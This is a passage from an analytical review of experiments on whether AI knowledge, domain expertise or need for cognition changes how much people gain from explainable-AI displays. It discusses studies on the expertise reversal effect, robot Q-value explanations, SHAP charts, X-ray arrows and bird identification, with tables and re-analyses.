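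Other researchers can test some of these ideas with the experiment's open dataset, HTW Berlin's *Standards for transparent AI in Human Resource Management (TRANKI)* (2025), which includes every survey item in German and English. For example, if the criteria led managers to make false inferences, those who saw them should have switched from "you can't tell" to a wrong "yes" or "no".

The same check would help assess Kalff and Simbeck's view that overconfidence explains the high group's poor scores. These managers rated their own AI skills highly and then did worst on the plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck infer that self-ratings can hide gaps in knowledge, and they want future studies to test what people know about AI. Overconfidence is plausible, but Kalff and Simbeck did not ask managers how sure they were of their answers. It also cannot fully explain the poor scores, since equally confident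 managers had the best score in the experiment when they saw the important features.

Their last recommendation is that companies that buy AI for HR also teach their staff how the specific tools work. The experiment supports this only indirectly. No one in it was trained, and managers who already considered themselves AI-literate did better with one panel, no better with another, and worse with the third. A course that only moved people from the low-literacy group to the high-literacy group would not have made the ranking criteria useful.

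## The view that novices gain the most

On this view, an explanation can help people only by giving them something they do not already have. Novices lack the most, so they should gain the most, and d should be negative.

Suppose a recruiter assumes that the software ranks applicants only by skill match. The "Important features" panel shows her that expected salary counts too, so her gain, b, is large. A colleague who has set up several such tools already expected that and learns almost nothing, so the colleague's gain, b + d, is close to zero.

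In a stronger version of this view, explanations hinder people who know a lot, so b + d is below zero. Psychologists who study teaching have often found this pattern.

### The expertise reversal effect

In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or even harmful as learners gain knowledge. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller reviewed the early evidence in 2003. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007) tabulated results from more than twenty sources, on subjects from electrical circuits to database software.

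The usual account of the effect starts from working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about and can handle only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has no practical limit and stores knowledge in organised structures called schemas. A schema takes up one place in working memory however much it contains, so an electrician may see one familiar circuit where a beginner sees a dozen wires and symbols.

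A beginner who gets only the diagram has to work out how the parts fit together by trial and error, which can use up all of working memory. Text that explains the diagram reduces this work. An electrician already has a schema for how the parts fit together. If the text is there, she still reads it and checks it against what she knows, which uses working memory without adding anything.

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested this in 1998 with trainees who were learning from electrical wiring diagrams. Some trainees studied diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them, and others studied the diagrams alone. The researchers compared the two formats when the trainees were beginners, trained them intensively, and then compared the formats again. The table gives the advantage of adding text, in standard deviations:

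| Advantage of diagram with text over diagram alone | As beginners | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and troubleshooting test | +1.67 | −0.44 |
| Fault-finding test | +1.89 | −0.88 |

On the troubleshooting test, b is 1.67 and b + d is −0.44, so d is −2.11. This difference is very large, but neither comparison had more than 30 trainees. After training, people also rated the diagram alone as easier to process.

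Unlike Kühl and colleagues or Kalff and Simbeck, the researchers changed the trainees' knowledge themselves, so differences in age or education cannot easily explain the result.

The working-memory explanation is less certain than the pattern it is meant to explain. Kalyuga describes a 1996 study by McNamara and colleagues, who added explanations to a science text. Readers who knew little about the subject benefited, while knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser version. McNamara and colleagues thought this was because knowledgeable readers engage more actively with a text that leaves gaps, not because the added explanations overload them. But both groups did better with the fuller version on questions that only required them to reproduce what the text said.

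### Whether an AI explanation resembles a lesson

In this research, "expertise" has a narrow meaning. Kalyuga remarks that even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that the term is also relative, and usually indicates where a learner stands between low and high knowledge of a specific area. So the effect could appear among HR managers even if none of them were AI engineers, but only if the more knowledgeable managers already knew the information in the explanation.

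Knowing about AI doesn't give people the information in most AI explanations. The text on a wiring diagram repeats what a trained electrician already knows, but a feature-importance panel reports which inputs counted in one particular model. A machine learning engineer from another company knows what feature importance is, but not that this tool ranked M. Muster first because of work experience and expected salary, so the panel is not redundant for her.

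The view that novices gain the most is more plausible for instructions on how to read an explanation. A novice may be unable to use a heat map without a note that the yellow areas influenced the AI's decision most, while an engineer gains nothing from the note.

In the same research, experts sometimes do better with the more demanding format. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues that Kalyuga reviews, some learners studied a worked-out procedure and others were told to imagine carrying it out. Novices did better by 0.99 standard deviations when they studied it, while more experienced learners did better by 1.24 when they imagined it, presumably because they had the schemas to do so.

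A SHAP plot with an unstated baseline seems more like the imagining exercise than the text on the wiring diagram, because the reader has to supply the missing knowledge. If so, working-memory theory predicts that the plot helps novices less than people who know AI, and that a plain-language guide to it helps novices more. This would reconcile the first two views, but it would also mean that the expertise reversal effect isn't evidence that novices gain the most from AI explanations in general.

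The trainees also had a different purpose from a recruiter who opens a panel. They were learning to find faults in circuits, and the tests measured how well they had learned. The recruiter wants to judge one ranking and may never need the information again.

### A loan-approval game with 15 players

Two recent studies look for the pattern with AI explanations themselves. In the smaller one, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) built a web game in which players reviewed loan applications with advice from an AI system. Each player used a good system that was about 90% accurate and a bad one that was about 65% accurate. Players saw either no explanation, feature importance, a more detailed explanation in context, or an interactive explanation they could query.

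Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation to 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with the detailed version and 4.22 with the interactive one. Sunny reports that having an explanation influenced novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated across both systems. This fits the view that novices gain the most, at least for trust, though more trust in a system that is wrong a third of the time is a doubtful benefit.

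But only 15 people played, an average of 1.25 for each combination of the four explanation conditions and three levels of AI familiarity, so one trusting novice could produce the result. Sunny doesn't report separate trust scores for novices and experts, or a test of the interaction between explanation and familiarity. The paper states that 15 people were enough to detect medium-sized effects at a strict significance level of .01. Under the usual assumptions, comparing just two separate groups to that standard would take more than 90 people in each.

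Sunny calls the results exploratory, and with this sample they can hardly be more than a reason to run a larger study.

### Text added to charts and heat maps

Truss and colleagues provide much better evidence. They recruited 128 participants online in August 2026 and preregistered their main hypotheses. The participants completed seven scenarios: predicting a person's job, credit risk, heart attack risk, demand for rental bikes, a patient's risk of death, manufacturing quality, and defects in circuit boards. Each scenario had its own chart or heat map, taken from published research.

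Everyone saw all seven twice, once with added text and once without. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the text from the image and some background on the model. Each text had six parts: what the AI system does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical implication. Without the text, participants still had a description of the scenario, the source of the data and the name of the chart type.

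After each scenario, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about whether they understood how the model works and one about whether they trusted its prediction.

| Average rating out of 5 | Chart alone | Chart with text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios. An earlier round, with 63 other people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, found gains of 0.43 and 0.30. These people used XAI tools somewhat less than the later group, so their larger gains would fit the view that novices gain the most. However, the difference between the rounds is small enough to be chance.

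About 56% of participants felt they understood more with the text, 19% showed no change, and 26% felt they understood less. The median gain in perceived understanding was only 0.14, equivalent to raising one of seven ratings by one point. Much of the average gain therefore came from a smaller number of people with large gains, so it is reasonable to ask who they were.

The evidence that text increased trust is weaker than the evidence that it increased perceived understanding. Participants who see the same chart with and without text can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Truss and colleagues therefore also compared only the first half of each session, when half the participants had seen charts with text and the other half had seen charts alone. The gain in perceived understanding was still 0.35. The gain in trust was 0.10 and not statistically significant, but this comparison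 uses half the data and is much less precise.

It is also unclear how much of the text people read. The circuit board text has about 200 words, which would take a fast reader around 40 seconds. Yet the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time to enter the ratings, and it was slightly longer without the text. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points. Participants may have skimmed for the one line they needed, such as what yellow means, or just seeing a tidy explanation may have made them feel informed. In the earlier round, the text nearly doubled the median time per page, from 21 to 41 seconds, so those participants probably read more of it.

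Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. They did not quiz participants, so their results don't show whether participants understood or only felt that they did. The possibility is worth taking seriously because managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study often felt better informed but answered no more questions correctly.

Everyone in the experiment also had the chart, so b here measures the effect of adding the text to an explanation, not the effect of an explanation on its own.

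### Two kinds of experience, two directions

To find out who gained most, Truss and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI and how often they used XAI tools. The table shows how the gain from the text changed with each step up these two scales, which is d in the formula:

| Change in the gain per step | More frequent use of XAI tools | More frequent use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | −0.156 | +0.159 |
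| Trust | −0.133 | +0.189 |

Someone one step below average in XAI use would gain about 0.51 points in perceived understanding (0.35 + 0.16), while someone one step above average would gain about 0.20. So people who seldom used XAI tools gained more on both outcomes. But frequent AI users gained more trust than infrequent ones. They also seemed to gain more understanding, though this result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

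The narrow meaning of expertise may explain this. Much of the text explained how to read a chart, which people who regularly use XAI tools may already know. People who talk to a chatbot every day have learned nothing about SHAP plots from it, and may just be more willing to believe text written by AI. On this interpretation, only the XAI scale measures the relevant knowledge, and its negative d supports the view that novices gain the most.

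The support is modest, however. The reported p-values for these exploratory tests are probably too small. The model behind them assumes that people with the same experience all gain the same amount. When Truss and colleagues allowed the gain to differ from person to person, the uncertainty around the average gain grew by about 60%. The same should apply roughly to the moderators. For AI use and trust, the test statistic would shrink as follows:

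√9.89 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.97, or p ≈ .05

The reported value was p = .002. With the same correction, both results for XAI tools would still be significant, at about p = .006.

The scales also have problems. About 95% of participants used AI at least weekly, so only around six people used it less often. The result for AI use therefore mostly compares frequent users with more frequent ones, and is weak evidence about people who rarely use AI. The XAI scale may partly measure general AI use, but then it is hard to explain why the two scales gave opposite results.

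### The ceiling effect

Novices can also appear to gain the most because of a ceiling effect in the rating scale. Someone who already rates a chart 5 out of 5 cannot rate it higher when text is added, however much the text helps.

For example, suppose the text improves everyone's understanding by one point, but the scale they use to report it stops at 5. A novice goes from 3 to 4 and reports a gain of 1. An experienced user would go from 4.5 to 5.5 but can only report 5, a gain of 0.5. The researcher calculates d = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, although the text helped both equally.

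The data from Truss and colleagues fit this account. People who used XAI tools more often gave higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise. Participants who gave low ratings without the text gained the most on both outcomes, though some of that may be regression to the mean. Across the scenarios, the two charts rated lowest without the text, a dense SHAP plot and the circuit-board heat map, also had the largest gains in perceived understanding when participants saw the text.

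All of this also fits the view that novices gain the most. Experienced users may have rated the charts highly because they could read them, which would leave little for the text to add. Truss and colleagues suggest this, and also that some participants may have been overconfident. A third possibility is that some people give high ratings on every scale. They would report using XAI tools constantly and understanding every chart, so their ratings would have no room to show a gain.

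A ceiling effect cannot easily explain the opposite result for AI use. Frequent AI users did not give noticeably higher ratings overall, so their ratings had about as much room to rise as anyone else's.

One partial remedy is a statistical model that treats the ratings as ordered categories instead of equally spaced points. Truss and colleagues fitted such a model and confirmed that the text raised both ratings on average, but they left the moderators out. A better remedy is a quiz hard enough that nobody gets close to full marks.

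Kalff and Simbeck's quiz was that hard, but their novices scored no higher with any of the three panels. The novices had also started ahead of the managers with high AI literacy, so the people who knew least about AI did not have the most to learn on that task.

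## The view that novices and experts misread explanations in different ways

Knowledge of AI may mostly change which mistakes people make when they read an explanation. In the two previous views, it makes an explanation either more useful or less useful.

Suppose the recruiting dashboard shows an unlabeled 0.83 next to M. Muster's name. A recruiter who has never studied AI may think anything so technical must come from a very capable system. A machine learning engineer may take 0.83 for a probability and feel she could check it if she needed to. Neither has learned why Muster came first, but both may now trust the ranking more.

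The argument for this view is that people seldom work through an explanation step by step and instead use mental shortcuts they learn from experience. An AI course gives them new ones. Students who spend months on assignments in which the numbers contain the answer may come to expect the same of numbers in general, in which case the course has replaced one bad shortcut with another.

### Three robots that acted identically

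Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, tested how 96 people with a background in AI and 83 people without one reacted to the same explanations. The first group were undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American university. They had recently sat exams on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The second group were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

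Many studies rely on self-ratings to separate novices from experts, but Ehsan and colleagues also used a five-question test on programming and AI. The students needed at least four correct answers to take part, and they averaged 4.7. The online workers could have no more than one, and they averaged 0.9. The groups did not differ significantly in age or education.

Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and that robots had to fetch their food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. All three made exactly the same moves, chosen by the same algorithm, and differed only in the text that appeared beside them:

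- The first robot's text gave reasons, for example that it needed "to wait patiently for a break between the boulders".
- The second robot's text only described the action: "I will stand still."
- The third robot's text was a list of five numbers, one for each possible action.

The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. The robot always takes the action with the highest value. When the second robot's text was "I will stand still", the highest number on the third robot's list was 2.07, for action 4, so action 4 must have been standing still. But the participants did not know what the numbers measured or which action each one belonged to. Even with labels, the list would have shown only that standing still had the highest estimated reward, not why, because the robot does not store that information.

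Participants then ranked the robots from first to third, with no ties, on five dimensions: how understandable the explanations were, how confident participants were that the robot could do its task, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after a failure. They also had to write a reason for each ranking.

### What each group preferred

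The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall in both groups, which did not differ significantly in how highly they ranked it. They disagreed about the other two robots, one that gave numbers and one that gave only a bare description. In the table, a value of 1 means that a group ranked these two about equally, and a value above 1 means that it favoured the one that gave numbers.

| Odds of a higher rank for numbers than for bare description | No AI background | AI background |
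|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Confidence | 0.27 | 1.12 |
| Intelligence | 0.82 | 2.48 |
| Friendliness | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Second chance | 0.20 | 1.06 |

The AI students favoured the numbers more than the online workers did on all five dimensions, and each difference was significant. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the description, yet considered the robot that displayed the numbers more intelligent. The online workers preferred the description on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

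The numbers still came last in both groups across all five dimensions combined. Ehsan and colleagues use "unwarranted faith in numbers" to mean that people credited the robot with qualities that a list of unlabelled numbers could not show, not that people liked the numbers best.

### Two routes to the same faith

The written answers suggest how this happened. Many of the AI students seem to have reasoned roughly as follows:

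1. The robot displays numbers, so it must be using mathematics.
2. Mathematics is logical, so the robot's decisions are probably logical too.
3. Somebody with the right training could use the numbers to find out what went wrong.

One student wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Another said they did not understand the robot's method but could see that it was calculating something. Several expected to be able to use the numbers later, for instance with pen and paper or after learning more about AI. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers had to do with reward.

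The online workers who were impressed by the numbers could not understand them, and concluded that something so hard to understand must come from a higher intelligence. One said they judged the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. Others associated numbers with precision and words with vagueness.

The groups also reacted differently to the bare description. Some students complained that it explained nothing, while some online workers found it reassuring. The robot moved right when its text was "I will move right", which suggested to these workers that it was working properly. But the software produced each sentence from the action, so the two would have matched even if the robot had been moving into the lava.

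### Whether the AI students over-trusted more

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the AI group was more prone to over-trust numbers. The robots were equally capable, so nobody had good grounds for calling one more intelligent than another. Only the AI students ranked the robot that gave numbers significantly above the one that gave a description on intelligence.

However, part of this result may come from the students' low opinion of the description, since one robot can rise in a forced ranking just because another falls. Ehsan and colleagues also compared the groups' intelligence rankings for each robot separately. The rankings of the robot with numbers did not differ significantly (p = .18), but the students ranked the robot with the description significantly lower than the other group did (p = .03).

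If every preference between equally capable robots is a mistake, both groups also made one in favoring the robot that gave reasons. A language system wrote that robot's explanations by imitating how a person might explain the same moves, and some of them were jokes. The numerical explanations, unlike these sentences, came from the Q-values that determined the robot's actions, so the least popular explanation was in one sense the most faithful.

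The students also had some reason to hope they could debug the robot. A developer with labelled Q-values could look for the moment when the robot overvalued a bad move, although the values would not show how it had learned to do so. But the students wrongly assumed they could do this with numbers they could not interpret.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to other people who know AI. These students had just been tested on the subject, and engineers who see meaningless output every week may be less impressed by it. Students and online workers also differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with technology could explain some of the differences.

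The experiment also predates its publication, since Ehsan and Riedl (2021) had already used it in *Explainability Pitfalls* to illustrate unintended harm from explanations. They contrast such harm with "dark patterns", designs that deliberately trick users, but warn that one can become the other. A company that knew that people trust numbers could display manipulated ones to win their trust. In 2021 this would probably have worked better than a fluent paragraph from a chatbot, which few people had used. Novices today may use quite different mental shortcuts.

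### Data scientists who trusted the charts

The best-known worry about over-trust among specialists comes from Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). In *Interpreting Interpretability*, they gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model treat being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

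Each data scientist explored the model with either SHAP or a tool that displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and is therefore easy to plot. On average they noticed only 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, although they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump at age 38. One of the others saw it clearly and did not know the reason for it, but decided it made sense. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

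Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all participants, about two-thirds considered the model ready. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and more than half did not understand them at all.

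These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of AI protects people from misreading explanations. But they do not show that such knowledge causes over-trust, because no novices took part. In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, were less willing to put the model into use, and were less confident that it was reasonable, though this last correlation was modest (r = −.27).

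There were exceptions. One person with four years' experience saw rearranged charts and found nothing wrong, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties. The analyses were also exploratory, and the accuracy questions were fairly easy, such as naming the third most important input. Still, the analyses suggest that specialists trust a faulty model less as they gain experience.

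### What later studies add

Kaur and colleagues hoped that interactive tools would make data scientists think more carefully, but in a follow-up, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), adding interactive elements did not help practitioners. Naqvi et al. (2026) still describe the success of interpretability tools in practice as mixed.

Newer evidence suggests that people who know AI over-trust it less than novices do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their minds. Wrong suggestions misled people with prior experience of AI 32.3% of the time and people without it 40.2% of the time. Text explanations were the most convincing format for the inexperienced, whether or not the AI was right.

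This outcome is better than a ranking of robots because it records what people did and whether they were right to do it. But the experienced group made the same mistake less often, rather than a different mistake. The gap may also come from an advantage they already had, unrelated to the explanations. With text, they still followed 36.9% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 51.1% of the right ones.

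Understanding a model can also reduce non-specialists' trust in it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested five explanation tools on biased models and found that people who understood the models better rightly trusted them less, largely because they noticed the bias.

These findings fit the common assumption about experts better than Ehsan and colleagues' result does. A 2025 case study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, draws on earlier research to describe experts as more critical of explanations, sometimes so critical that they trust a system too little, and lay users as more likely to rely on it too much. It recommends that explanations build trust among experts and encourage critical thinking among lay users. But if the AI students are typical, some experts are already too trusting and do not need explanations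 that build more trust.

The results may be compatible if over-trust rises with a first course and falls with later experience. Students who have taken one course know enough to recognise that numbers matter but may not have seen many models fail, while the more experienced people in Kaur and colleagues' survey probably had. A straight-line formula such as the one for d could not represent this pattern. None of these studies tested for it, and a study that did would need to include complete novices, students and experienced engineers.

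### Whether different mistakes refute moderation

If AI knowledge changes how people respond to an explanation, it moderates the explanation's effect. This view is therefore compatible with moderation, and Ehsan and colleagues' results are a clear example of moderation.

They designed the bare description as a neutral baseline, which makes it the nearest thing in the experiment to having no explanation. This table shows how the groups ranked the other two robots against it, over all five dimensions:

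| Odds of a higher rank than bare description | No AI background | AI background | Second column ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 3.3 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Numbers | 0.14 | 0.62 | 4.3 |

With odds, researchers measure moderation by dividing instead of subtracting, so a ratio of 1 corresponds to a d of zero. Both ratios are above 1, so the AI students responded more favourably than the online workers to both explanations. The regression treats each person's 15 rankings as unrelated, so it overstates how certain these ratios are. The result for numbers would probably hold under a stricter test, but the result for reasons might not.

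For perceived benefit, d is positive, as the view that explanations need prior knowledge predicts. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a positive d means a real advantage for people who know AI, because the students rated the numbers more highly even though they couldn't interpret them. A study that only asked people to rate the explanations could easily have reported that AI knowledge helps people benefit from technical detail.

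A d of zero can also mislead. Suppose a tool makes six bad recommendations and people catch four on their own. The designer adds a panel with both a confident paragraph and a list of scores. Both groups now catch only two, novices because the paragraph persuades them and engineers because the scores reassure them. In the formula, b is −2 and d is 0, so AI knowledge seems not to matter. Yet removing the paragraph would help only the novices, and removing the scores would help only the engineers.

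Nobody has shown that this happens, because rankings and interviews cannot measure how many correct decisions people lose. Participants in the robot experiment made no decisions, and trusting one robot over another could not have hurt them because all three were equally good. What people say about their trust may also not match what they do. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which self-reported trust diverged from how much people relied on a system. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found that non-technical users felt they understood an AI system less well once somebody examined their understanding. Nobody did this with the AI students who believed they could decode the numbers.

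A better experiment would use robots that differ in ability and ask both groups to predict which one will end up in the lava. If the students' accuracy fell more when they saw meaningless numbers, and the online workers' accuracy fell more when they saw a plausible but false reason, that would be good evidence that the groups make different mistakes.

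## The view that subject knowledge or thinking style matters more than AI literacy

Unlike the previous three views, the fourth holds that knowledge of AI makes little difference to users. On this view, studies that find a difference are mostly measuring the effect of some other trait. The main traits proposed are domain expertise and need for cognition.

The case for this view starts from what a user has to do when the AI is wrong. To reject a ranking that puts someone first for an accounts job because of a forklift licence, a recruiter has to:

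1. read the panel instead of accepting the ranking,
2. know what an accounts job requires, and
3. conclude that the licence should not have counted.

A course on machine learning would not teach her what accountants do, and it might not make her any keener to check.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues studied how 26 people decided when to override an AI system. The participants drew on intuitions about the likely outcome, which inputs should matter, and where AI tends to fail. Intuitions about outcomes and inputs come mostly from knowing the task, which gives some support to the view that subject knowledge matters more than AI literacy. But a sense of where AI fails is close to AI literacy, so AI literacy may also matter.

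This view leaves open who gains more from an explanation. People who know the task may gain more because they can tell when an explanation makes no sense, or less because they would often have been right without it.

### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested the same types of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the reoffending task.

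For each of 32 predictions, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. A control group saw no explanation. The others saw feature importance, feature contribution (how far each input pushed that particular prediction), similar past cases, or a counterfactual. Wang and Yin checked whether each type of explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

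On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contribution explanations did more of them than the other types, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people calibrated their trust. This suggests people need to know something about a task before an explanation can help them.

However, Wang and Yin compared two tasks rather than two kinds of people. The tasks differ in more than familiarity, and knowing more about crime than about forests does not make anyone an expert on reoffending. Comparing people within one task would be more direct. Their entry survey covered both familiarity with the task and literacy about algorithms, so the same data could help show which is associated with a larger gain.

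### X-ray advice for radiologists and other doctors

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared how doctors with different expertise performed the same task. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

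Each doctor reviewed eight patients and received written findings and a diagnosis for each. For half the patients, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray also marked the area that had determined the diagnosis. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had actually prepared all of the advice, and all of it was correct. Gaube and colleagues had to drop two of the eight cases because those two had no arrows.

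| Effect of adding arrows | Other doctors | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | +5.66 points (p = .042) | +3.41 points (p = .120) |
| Rated quality of the advice, out of 7 | +0.24 (p = .011) | +0.11 (p = .195) |

The less expert doctors gained more on both measures, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that they benefited considerably. But the gains in accuracy differ by only 2.25 points, and the regression did not include an interaction between arrows and expertise. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for one gain and 2.2 for the other, so a rough test is:

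2.25 ÷ √(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 0.63, or p ≈ .5

A difference this size could easily be chance. Confirming it would take roughly twenty times as many doctors.

The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right 95% of the time and the other doctors 87%. On the hardest case, the arrows seem to have helped the radiologists a good deal too.

A bigger problem is that the measure of accuracy can't show who would catch a mistake. The advice was always right, and a diagnosis counted as correct if the doctor agreed with it. A doctor who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The larger gain among the less expert doctors may therefore show only that arrows made them more likely to agree. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice.

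Doctors who rated their knowledge of AI higher also diagnosed more accurately. Each step up a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.34, and being a radiologist multiplied them by 2.20. Neither figure measures who gained from the arrows, since both cover diagnoses made with and without them. Radiologists also rated their AI knowledge higher than the other doctors did, which Gaube and colleagues think might explain the link between AI knowledge and accuracy.

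*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a smaller medical study, found nearly equal gains for lung cancer specialists and other doctors. Ten of each predicted how patients would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model and SHAP explanations. The specialists' sensitivity (the share of positive cases they identified) rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the other doctors' rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Because the doctors received the model and the explanations together, it is unclear how much the explanations added.

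### Bird experts and explanations that did not fit

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) included mistakes in a bird identification task to test whether expertise helps people catch them. They gave 136 people a short test and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

Each person then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or three photos of similar birds. The AI was wrong about six of the 12. Half the explanations were also incorrect, meaning they did not fit the species the AI had named. For example, the AI might correctly name a Nashville warbler but show photos of three other species.

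| Birds identified correctly | Alone | With AI and explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, sentence | 6% | 46% | 40 |
| Non-experts, photos | 8% | 43% | 35 |
| Experts, sentence | 48% | 57% | 9 |
| Experts, photos | 46% | 55% | 10 |

Non-experts gained about four times as much as experts, but they scored slightly below the 50% they would have got by copying every AI answer. The AI's mistakes did them little harm because they could identify so few birds themselves. The experts scored higher than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers.

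Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so these gains do not show what explanations add. The study can show how much it matters whether an explanation fits the AI's answer. Non-experts scored 49% when the photos fitted and 37% when they did not. When the explanations were sentences, the scores were 49% and 43%.

Spitzer and colleagues also tested whether expertise moderates this effect. It did for one outcome, which was how often people who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer. A fitting explanation encouraged this switch more among non-experts than among experts (p = .001). One sentence in the paper states the opposite result for non-experts, but the separate figures for each group agree with the regression. Expertise did not significantly moderate the effect on the number of birds identified correctly.

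The result that fits the fourth view least well is that photos matching the AI's wrong answer led many experts to abandon a correct one. When experts had named a bird correctly and the AI then named the wrong species, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photos did not fit the AI's answer. They kept it only 29% of the time if all three photos showed the species the AI had named.

Non-experts showed no such drop, but that is weak evidence that they resist the AI's mistakes better. The 25 non-experts who saw photos gave only about 25 correct first answers in total, and the AI was probably wrong on about half of those birds, so the evidence comes from only about a dozen answers.

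In another 2025 experiment, *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills tested whether experts and novices need different kinds of help. They asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to use an AI tool to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. One version of the tool recommended a single option and used feature importance to justify it. The other let users test their own hypotheses and gave feedback on them. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

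No difference between experts and novices was significant. The largest difference in performance was on the cases with wrong recommendations, where novices seemed to do worse with the hypothesis-testing version while experts did not (p = .21). With 21 people, this is very weak evidence, and the paper is inconsistent about which version a positive score favours. Both versions included explanations, so the experiment compares two kinds of support rather than testing an explanation against no explanation.

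### Need for cognition

A user who knows the task still has to look at the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) raised the concern that help of this kind may mainly serve people who like thinking. In their experiment, a simulated AI advised people on how to change a meal's ingredients to lower its carbohydrates. Some people received the advice with a simple explanation, while others used a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that interrupts quick judgement, for example by making users decide for themselves before they see the advice.

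The forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than simple explanations did, but people high in need for cognition gained more from them than people low in it. The high group generally performed better than the low group, yet liked and trusted the forcing functions less than the simple explanations.

This result shows who gained from forcing functions, which the designers used to make users think harder. People sometimes apply it to explanations in general, but it doesn't establish whether an explanation that is simply displayed on the screen favours the same people.

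Cau and Spano (2025) review earlier studies and show that they disagree about whether need for cognition changes how explanations affect people. In a 2019 experiment on music recommendations, explanations raised the confidence of people low in need for cognition and lowered it among people high in it. A follow-up in 2020 found no such effect. The results may differ because users had to open the explanations in the first experiment, while the explanations were always visible in the second. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people high in need for cognition learned more about nutrition when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that the trait had no effect on overreliance in a difficult maze task.

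Cau and Spano then ran their own experiment, reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, in which 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications. They compared no AI help, an AI prediction alone, and a prediction with one of four types of explanation: similar cases, feature importance, rules or counterfactuals. They showed the AI's advice straight away because they wanted to test explanations without forcing people to think first.

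People low and high in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how much mental effort the task took. Both groups gave the most importance to the details of the loan, then to the explanation, then to the AI's prediction and confidence.

The type of explanation mattered more. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than other explanations. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also increased people's reliance on it and reduced their mental effort. Feature importance explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions.

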